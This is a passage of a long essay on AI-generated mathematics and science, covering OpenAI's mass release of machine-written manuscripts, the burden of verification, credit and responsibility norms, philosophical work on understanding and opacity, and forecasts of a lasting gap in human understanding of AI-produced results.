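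Most of these requests would move work from readers to the company. Better write-ups that cut each reader's time from 40 hours to 20 would save 28,760 hours across the 719 manuscripts. AGMAI points out that language models can already greatly improve a first draft, so better write-ups are a modest request to make of a company that has just used a language model to solve research problems.

The request for a literature search followed problems with the ten results that OpenAI published in August. Scientific American reports that experts found two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem one of the proofs extends, presumed that the proof was correct because it came with Lean code. But in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*,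 he called the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". Publishing more of a model's reasoning may not help if specialists can't follow it.

Readers can't judge what a success means without knowing how many attempts failed. OpenAI said that each August result had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving. If nine attempts failed for every one that succeeded, each result cost closer to $20,000. In October OpenAI published about one family of results for every 11 problems it had posed, but it left out results it didn't consider significant, so this ratio isn't a success rate.

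AGMAI called the October release the beginning of human understanding, not its completion, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. About 40 mathematicians who met with OpenAI in August had urged it to publish papers explaining its results. *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens* reports that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who attended the meeting, thinks the company did not follow this advice. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release of over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026).

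### What outsiders cannot check without the model

OpenAI kept testing unreleased models on advanced problems. It argues that it needs these tests to develop tools that scientists can later use, and said in October that it was working towards releasing the model. AGMAI worries that the practice creates a two-tier system in which companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

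Anyone can check a published proof, so a theorem is no less certain when the model that produced it is secret. But outsiders can't check how the company got the proof. They can't confirm that one agent answered one prompt, find out how often the same prompt fails, or see whether the model had learned the key idea from somebody's unpublished draft. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland said people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until they can use the model to repeat the results. They would also need the prompts to do that.

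Days before OpenAI's release, Meta announced that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems. The mathematicians had used an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), so other people could try the same approach, which made it easier to test than OpenAI's.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company has offered 100,000 researchers free access to its best ChatGPT models, but the offer excludes a model it keeps for internal use. Access can also be uneven among academics. In *Getting Access*, Woit repeats a rumour that a small group of American theorists was negotiating preferential access with the leading companies. He also says that some physicists at a workshop in Santa Barbara wouldn't discuss their ideas in front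 of people connected with those companies, for fear of losing them to someone with a better model. This is hearsay, but if the fear is common, scientists may become less willing to discuss unfinished work, and colleagues often catch mistakes early in those discussions.

### Release at once, or check first?

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts before anyone outside the company had refereed them, but gave its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of physicists. For a month after the proof was announced, the public had no written argument to check.

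Douglas and colleagues, the members of the committee, defend a short, fixed delay. They argue that it lets a committee publish the material with an account of what it establishes and of any faults, like those they had found in the formal statement and the credits. They compare the delay to arXiv's practice of holding papers for a few days while moderators look at them. They also wanted a policy they could apply to anyone who sent them an important claim, not only OpenAI.

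AGMAI was among their critics and called for the immediate release of the details, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October said that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress, Hindustan Times reports. Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that newspapers were repeating misleading claims while the committee withheld material that could have been used to test them. He also thought withholding the manuscript had become pointless once outside groups were deriving their own explanations from the Lean code.

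The comparison with arXiv has a weakness. When arXiv holds a paper, it also holds back the title, so nobody is asked to believe an unseen result, whereas OpenAI announced its result before the check was over. A company could avoid most of the harm the critics describe by waiting until the check was finished. If it worried about losing credit, it could publish a hash, a short code computed from the proof file. When the proof came out, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the company had that exact file on the earlier date.

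The October release offers some support to both sides. Someone found the sign error within a day of publication, which suggests that openness works, but a modest check beforehand might have stopped three faulty papers from being published.

A committee also can't examine many results. If five people had spent two weeks on each of the 372 families in the October release, as the physicists did on one theorem, the work would have taken 3,720 person-weeks, or more than 70 years for one person. Most of those theorems are easier to state than the existence of a quantum field theory, but delaying release for expert review still makes sense only for a few major claims. It seems better to release the rest immediately, with the unchecked parts clearly labeled.

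The committee ended up close to this position. It still favors a short delay, but concluded that the group applying such a rule shouldn't also set it. It wants physicists to discuss the question openly, preferably through a professional society. Until then, it will immediately release whatever it receives.

### Credit and responsibility

Researchers' time for reading each other's work is scarce partly because universities give so little credit for it. A mathematician who spends six months making someone else's proof clear has traditionally had less to show a hiring committee than one who proves a minor new theorem. Lei and Ren's account of the Navier–Stokes proof is an example of this explanatory work.

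Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should change. The resulting *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) recommends that departments stop giving most of the credit to whoever first proves a result, particularly when an AI tool can supply the proof with little effort. It recommends that hiring and promotion also reward people who turn verified AI proofs into readable mathematics, formalise results, ask good questions or maintain shared resources. Job applicants might submit explanatory videos or evidence that they can write for different audiences. The report also recommends that papers using a theorem cite the account most helpful to readers, so that good expositors can receive citations that now go to the first proof.

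Departments could start on this immediately. It wouldn't produce more specialists soon, but it would give existing ones a reason to spend more than 200 hours a year on other people's proofs. According to the report, the changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty. Hiring committees would have to judge whether an exposition is accurate and clear, which takes longer than counting theorems.

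Someone must also answer for mistakes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), drafted by 16 researchers, places responsibility for a published result exclusively with its human authors, whatever tools they used, including responsibility for the correctness of the argument and the completeness of the citations. The declaration came out on 2 June, more than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It asks authors to disclose their tools and to make reviewing easier with precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. It also suggests that professional bodies could require a human description of the central argument in any proof that an automated tool produced.

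The Harvard report also says that neither formal checking nor AI review relieves authors of responsibility, and that authors should together understand their paper in detail. These rules work well for a mathematician who uses a chatbot, but they don't fit a manuscript with no human author. Companies now release such manuscripts, which is why AGMAI has its second category. If a lemma in one of them is wrong, the company can withdraw the file, as OpenAI did, but nobody may be able to explain what the argument was meant to do.

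The declaration also insists that mathematicians keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues, and that press releases and blog posts can't replace them. This is a sensible rule for deciding which results count as established. But journals are already short of referees, and on the assumptions above, reviewing one October release would take 300 referees most of a year.

Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, argues that the declaration's recommendations protect the culture of mathematicians more than the values of mathematics, and that mathematicians should instead develop new standards for recognition, tenure and machine-generated results. The Harvard report develops some of these standards. But the old culture's practice of making one person answer for each argument is useful, because a reader who is stuck on page 90 can write to the author.

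## Does it matter if a correct result is understood by nobody?

A reader who is stuck can get help from the author only if the author understood the work. "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000), a one-page story published in Nature, imagines a world where ordinary people can no longer follow the scientists who make discoveries. It is written as an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, now do the research and send their findings directly from brain to brain. Journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant ordinary scientists.

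Those scientists now interpret metahuman work, some by deciphering papers and others by taking devices apart to learn the principles behind them. Critics compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could buy European steel. The editor replies that interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and that people may notice applications metahumans would never think of. Lei and Ren's rewriting of the Navier–Stokes proof looks a little like this work, but Chiang's characters face a biological barrier that Lei and Ren did not.

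### What understanding is for

The best-known argument that correct results are not enough comes from *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the American geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems, because the second question assumes that theorems are what they produce. He observed that people new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't want the list. He thought the quarrel over the four-colour proof reflected a desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

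*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote this essay without its context. Thurston was defending his work against Frank Quinn and Arthur Jaffe, who had used it as an example of mathematics that relied too heavily on intuition. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston had steered the discussion away from reliability, and that his analysis might suit other sciences better than mathematics. Lean can now settle whether many theorems are reliable, but the rest of Thurston's case is still open to debate.

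Carl Hempel dismissed understanding as a psychological by-product of science. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks later proposed a test for it, and *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) adopts that test. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. By this test, discovering the best battery material ever made would not count as understanding if chemists couldn't use the principles behind it elsewhere.

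Understanding a result matters in practice because it can expose a mistake in the question as well as in the answer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an example from the 1990s, when researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed care. Testing the predictions on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern.

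Understanding also lets people apply a method to a new problem. Suppose someone has certified that every number leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3, and a colleague needs the same result for numbers leaving remainder 2 when divided by 3. The certified theorem doesn't cover that case, but someone who understands the proof can see that it carries over. The number isn't a multiple of 3, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 2, and if they all left 1, so would the number.

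The same knowledge shows where the argument stops working. The number 14 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, but its prime factors, 2 and 7, both leave remainder 2. The argument worked for 4 and 3 because it had to deal with only two possible remainders, whereas 5 allows four. A certificate for the original theorem does not show this limit, because the theorem is not about division by 5.

People also need understanding to decide what to work on. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) describes a 1999 thought experiment by Yehuda Rav about an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would destroy mathematics, because mathematicians invent their concepts and methods while searching for proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports a similar view from Maryna Viazovska,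 who finds the value of mathematics in asking meaningful questions and understanding the answers.

Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed his papers, which were hard to learn from, and a system that offered newcomers little credit once he had proved the main theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on the notes. This is one man's recollection of two different subjects, but it suggests that correct theorems can discourage research if people can't learn from them.

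Finally, many mathematicians want understanding for its own sake. In a 2010 post quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Thurston wrote, "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) goes further and argues that papers written without human understanding have little value to mathematicians even if they prove important theorems. But these arguments give a taxpayer who only wants results no reason to pay mathematicians. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that funders may decide they no longer need to fund human understanding if machines can produce and check proofs.

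### When a method is opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined terms for this problem before modern AI existed. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that matters for knowing the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of that, given human limits. Humphreys (2009) argued in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that most computer simulations are essentially opaque, because no person or group can follow so many steps.

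At one minute a line, reading the original 17.4 million lines of Lean in the Riemann proof would take one person 145 years of full-time work. The shortened version, at 76,000 lines, would take about eight months. Shortening the proof therefore made it possible for one person to read, but it will stay opaque until somebody spends the time, and perhaps for longer if the ideas are hard.

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Crooked Timber (2026) partly supports them, noting that people have long lived with processes whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they couldn't, including much of what goes on in their own brains. Humphreys replied that science had never before automated the path from theory to application so completely. Scientists now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which he called the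 anthropocentric predicament. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, adds that some opacity doesn't come from any limitation of the person, so better training would not remove it.

What a person needs to know also depends on what they want to do. A Lean file can be clear enough for someone who only wants to trust the theorem, but too opaque to help someone reuse the idea.

### The case for using results that nobody understands

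People already rely every day on things they don't understand, including people who object to relying on results that nobody understands. A biologist can use a microscope without knowing the optics. Thurston described how, as a student, he learned to cite theorems whose proofs he hadn't read because people in the field were comfortable with them. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes a description of papers with 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part. But readers of such a paper can ask the author who understands the part in question, which readers of OpenAI's October manuscripts can't do.

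Mathematicians can also use a certified theorem to prove other theorems. According to what philosophers call the Standard View, a written proof justifies a theorem because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. If so, having the formal proof is enough to justify the theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson reject this view and argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, was valuable because it contained the plan that Appel and Haken later followed. But Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that many defenders of the Standard View agree that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. Both sides can therefore accept that a certificate justifies belief in a theorem and still want a proof to offer more than correctness.

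Some people welcome correct results that nobody understands. Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist, told the Stanford symposium that certified proofs of things mathematicians care about but don't understand would be among the most exciting events, "kind of like space aliens landing", The Stanford Daily reports. Freedman is chief science officer of the AI company Logical Intelligence, according to Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, so he has a commercial interest. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a more philosophical argument by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. He wrote that if mathematical truths exist whether or not people can grasp them, people should welcome machines that find and confirm the ones "that we find useful". That condition still requires some understanding, because somebody has to know what a theorem means to find it useful.

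AI systems might also understand the results and explain them to people. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* replies that it doesn't assume this and asks only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before accepting a result. Krenn and colleagues propose testing whether an AI system understands a theory by having it teach the theory to a student, after which a referee questions each of them separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the system passes. They believe that anything a machine truly understands can be taught to people, so in their view it is doubtful that a machine could understand something it could never teach them.

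*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) finds it unclear whether a system must itself understand a discovery to help people understand it. The chess study gives some reason for this doubt, since grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves even though it explained nothing. But even a model that understands a proof is of little use to outsiders until its owner releases the model.

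Bubeck's claim that people can't outsource understanding is true of individuals, since nobody can learn a proof for someone else. But communities routinely divide understanding among their members, and most mathematicians are content if some colleague understands the theorems they cite. Whether an AI system could be that colleague depends on whether it can answer new questions correctly and whether people can tell when it doesn't.

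### Believing that one understands

People may also fail to notice that they have stopped understanding. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three illusions that AI tools could encourage:

- **Explanatory depth.** A scientist whose model predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy believes she understands why it happens.
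- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists think they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists think a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

They warn that researchers in a field could come to favour one kind of question and method, and produce more while understanding less. They don't expect better models to solve this, because people may trust a more convincing system more readily. As evidence, they cite experiments in which people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon felt that they understood it better themselves. Readers who are told that Lean has verified a theorem might be affected in the same way.

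Later studies support parts of this argument. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested 85 people on two learning tasks. Those who used a standard AI assistant learned the least but rated their understanding highly. Those given guided hints learned the most. A version that made people explain the material to their future selves brought their confidence closest to what they knew, but took more mental effort. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

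The claim about whole fields is harder to test. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) comes closest, with an analysis of about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 per cent narrower. That fits the worry that AI will narrow what scientists study, although they may simply use AI where there is already plenty of data. The study also doesn't show whether scientists were unaware of the narrowing.

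*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that the problem can arise without illusions of understanding. A university could credit a polished AI-written text as a research achievement even if everyone involved knew how it was produced. If so, teaching scientists to doubt their own understanding would address only part of the problem.

### A lemma and a drug

Mathematicians were using the Riemann hypothesis to prove other results long before anyone claimed to have proved it. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by less than √x log x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the formula puts the error below 4 × 10²⁰, so at least the first 17 or so digits of the estimate are reliable. Once Lean had accepted Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis,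 mathematicians could use Schoenfeld's bound without relying on an unproved assumption, and nobody had to understand the proof to do so.

For a lemma, the worry about where a result stops applying is weak, because the statement lists its conditions and Lean rejects any use of the lemma without a proof that they hold. The worry about asking the wrong question is serious, but it concerns the statement and its definitions, which people can understand without reading the proof. Not understanding the proof becomes a problem when a lemma is close to what someone needs but doesn't quite fit. Someone who wants a similar result for functions that Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover has to know how his chain of transformations works, or ask an AI system to start again. Few people would mind if nobody understood a routine estimate, but many number theorists chose their field partly because they wanted to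 know why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years without knowing how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. It still made sense for patients to take it before then, because good evidence that a drug works and is reasonably safe matters far more to someone with a headache than knowing its mechanism.

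A drug, however, has no list of conditions that a program can enforce. If a dangerous side effect strikes one user in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has a 74 per cent chance of containing no case. Doctors who know how a drug works may know which side effects to look for. Aspirin, for example, blocks the production of prostaglandins, which help protect the stomach lining, and this helped explain why it can cause stomach bleeding. Chemists also applied this knowledge to a new problem, designing painkillers that were gentler on the stomach, though one of them, Vioxx, turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks.

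Knowing a mechanism can also make people overconfident. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. Doctors had judged the drugs by their effect on heartbeats instead of on survival, and they discovered the mistake through a trial rather than a better theory.

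So understanding how a drug works matters most for predicting where it will fail and for designing the next one, but it can't replace a trial. The argument that understanding is a goal in itself is much weaker here, because it would be strange for a patient to refuse an effective treatment until somebody could explain it.

### Does relying on AI erode the skill of checking it?

Even people who are happy to use results they don't understand need somebody who can tell when a result is wrong. Several studies suggest that relying on AI can weaken this ability.

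In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam where nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

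These people were learning something new, whereas a referee already has the skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) gives more reason to worry about skills people already have. Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study didn't assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

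None of these studies involved mathematicians checking proofs, and reading a formal statement is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen. But a field can lose understanding without AI. By 1994, Thurston thought that few mathematicians understood nearly as much about foliations as specialists had two decades earlier, although his most important theorems were in print.

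## How likely is a lasting gap, and how soon could it come?

Foliations lost most of their experts within about two decades, and AI had nothing to do with it. For AI to leave a field in that state, four things would all have to happen:

1. AI systems produce most of the field's results.
2. Trained people can't follow those results unaided.
3. AI-written explanations don't help them enough.
4. Journals, universities and companies accept the results anyway.

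The forecast also depends on what counts as lasting. A gap could reasonably be called lasting if, for most of a field's important results, nobody can give a talk about the result and take questions five years after it came out. Five years is arbitrary, but it is about as long as a doctorate, so a motivated newcomer would have had time to learn the material.

The chance of a lasting gap is the product of the chances of the four conditions, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that by the late 2030s there is an 80 per cent chance that AI systems produce most new mathematics, a 70 per cent chance that people can't follow it unaided and a 60 per cent chance that institutions accept it regardless. If AI-written explanations have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of a lasting gap is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6, or about 3 per cent. It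 rises to about 10 per cent if the explanations have a 30 per cent chance of failing, and to about 20 per cent if they have a 60 per cent chance.

All four numbers count equally in this calculation, but the one for the failure of explanations matters most because it is the least certain. Sensible estimates of the chance that AI will produce most new mathematics might range from 60 to 95 per cent, which changes the answer by a factor of 1.6. For the failure of explanations, someone could argue for anything from 5 to 80 per cent, which changes the answer by a factor of 16.

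### Will AI systems produce most of a field's results?

In mathematics, benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). That May, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had given a 4 per cent chance to a score of 90 per cent or more by the end of the year (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*).

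Part of the last jump may come from a change in the test. In June Epoch AI, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, released a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, so the older scores were probably too low. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had seen 28 of the 48 problems used to test GPT-5.4 Pro, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have raised the model's score, since it solved 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the other 20. Epoch AI says the difference may be due to chance.

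FrontierMath problems have known answers, so they are a poor guide to research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős collected or posed and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom had picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A system had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Companies can spend far more than $300 on a problem, as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes, but they can't yet solve any problem they choose at a modest price.

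Mathematics preprints are a more direct measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial research contribution, far short of a majority. Some of the rise may reflect more disclosure rather than more use, because the Leiden Declaration asked authors in June to report their tools. The count also leaves out work that companies publish elsewhere, such as OpenAI's October release.

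AI research itself may be closer to automation, but most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic says, based on its internal records, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026. The share was 1 per cent in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5), which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL4, the AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reports no work at AL5. Its *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software in May.

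OpenAI's figures are self-reported too. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in mid-August. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. Agents are some way from that now, because people still choose what to work on, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

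Such reports warrant caution. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a survey on how staff used the models. These faults don't show that the newer figure of 26 per cent is wrong, but no outsider has yet confirmed it.

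Independent experts expect much slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected it in 2047. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its experts are substantially underestimating progress.

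Those dates are also for a more demanding milestone than AI dominating one field of research. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could produce most new theorems long before it could do a good lawyer's job, so someone can accept the 2050 forecast and still expect AI to dominate mathematics within a few years.

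### What have researchers predicted about understanding?

Researchers have made predictions about whether people will understand AI-produced science, but hardly anyone has given a numerical estimate. Surveys and prediction markets ask when AI systems will pass a test, prove a theorem or do a job, but none appears to have asked how many of the results a person will be able to explain.

The most direct prediction, in *Math after AI* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog Windows on Theory, is that people could keep up with AI advances. According to the post, universities routinely teach undergraduates quantum mechanics and general relativity, which took brilliant people centuries to reach. Abstraction made this possible, because a student can learn one general idea instead of the many cases that led to it. AI systems could compress their own findings in the same way. People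 may still not follow every step, according to the post, just as nobody now checks by hand that a program has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

This history is good evidence that people can eventually absorb very difficult ideas. It is weaker evidence that they can do so quickly, since physicists needed decades to turn quantum mechanics into an undergraduate course, and they weren't receiving new theories every month at the time.

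Elliot Glazer, another mathematician, expects that people will be able to understand important mathematics by breaking its ideas into pieces as small as they like. He thinks those who expect incomprehensible results are generalising from odd cases, such as chess endgames in which computers have found a forced checkmate that takes more than 500 moves. There may be no shorter explanation of such a win than the moves themselves. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto agrees, but can imagine a future in which nobody bothers to understand the mathematics. His nightmare is a profession that uses AI systems like slot machines for theorems, fails to train its successors and fades away, though he doesn't call this likely.

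Alex Kontorovich answered that somebody has to pay the electricity bill, and asked why anyone would pay for results that people don't value. This is a good argument about pure mathematics, but it is weaker when a result, such as a faster algorithm, is worth money to people who don't understand it. It also depends on people continuing to decide what the machines work on.

David Bessis, who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, is more pessimistic. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he expects formal mathematics to split into a readable layer and a layer of correct results that no human has understood. He illustrates the problem with one of his own theorems, which was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. Other mathematicians later used those definitions more than the theorem. Like the Fields medallists, he thinks an AI system can solve a famous problem without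 inventing such concepts, in which case an explanation of its proof may contain no good concept.

Some early evidence supports him. In February 2026, OpenAI and others used AI to attempt ten research-level problems. Litt, whose assessment Bessis quotes, thought the attempts together had correctly solved six to eight of them. He noticed that the human authors had often developed new objects and terminology to capture what they were doing, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Those models are now out of date, but specialists made similar complaints about the manuscripts OpenAI released in the autumn.

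Explanations could lag behind proofs because, as Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind*, current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. A program can check a proof within minutes, but finding out whether an explanation has taught somebody something takes a person and a good deal of time. Researchers may solve this by training models on some measure of what readers learn. If they don't, a company could have a system that proves nearly anything but explains its proofs no better than today's models do.

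Other mathematicians have predicted that they will spend less time proving theorems and more time as critics, translators, conductors and experimentalists (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Translators could keep the gap small, but only if someone hires them. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) shares Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding rather than theorems. Departments that agreed would have a strong reason to pay for translation even if machines produced every new theorem.

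### Mathematics, laboratory science and AI research

The four conditions don't apply equally to every field. The percentages in this table are invented, like those for mathematics above, and only show how differences between fields could affect the result.

| Illustrative chance by the late 2030s | Mathematics | Laboratory science | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems produce most results | 80% | 40% | 80% |
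| People can't follow them unaided | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Institutions accept them anyway | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Lasting gap, if explanations have a 10% chance of failing | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Lasting gap, if they have a 30% chance | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Lasting gap, if they have a 60% chance | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Results are easiest to check in mathematics, so AI systems can produce correct ones there faster than in any other field. But mathematicians care unusually strongly about why a theorem is true, and they control their own journals and appointments. They could refuse full credit to results that nobody can explain, as the Leiden Declaration and the Harvard report partly recommend. However, the Yang–Mills committee vouched for a formal theorem without claiming to fully understand the written proof, and few people objected to that part of its work.

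Experiments limit how fast laboratory science can move. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude can design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, at least as well as leading human experts. Someone still has to make each protein and measure whether it attaches, which gives people time to think about the results. But institutions would probably accept a useful result without an explanation, as doctors did with aspirin. A lasting gap here might be thousands of molecules that work for reasons nobody has looked into.

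AI research seems the field most at risk of a lasting gap. Researchers already work with systems they can't fully explain, and Pachocki writes that the results of training experiments become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. A company can adopt a new training method as soon as it produces a better model, without having to persuade a referee. Outsiders often can't read the work because it is a trade secret.

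People inside the companies can't read much of it either. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint reports that an automatic system flags about 100,000 records of their work every week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. These reviews look for dangerous behaviour rather than scientific ideas, but they give a sense of how little of the work people see.

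Commercial pressure adds to the problem. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, speeding up everything else can make the project at most five times faster. To go beyond that, the company has to review faster or review less. Anthropic expects a future in which AI makes research far more efficient while people keep control of its direction. People who direct research need to understand at least the main results, so the company would have a reason to pay for explanations. It would have less reason to do so if an AI system set its own research questions. Pachocki calls keeping people part of the improvement process the core challenge of automating AI research, which suggests that he doesn't expect it to happen by itself.

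### Three possible outcomes

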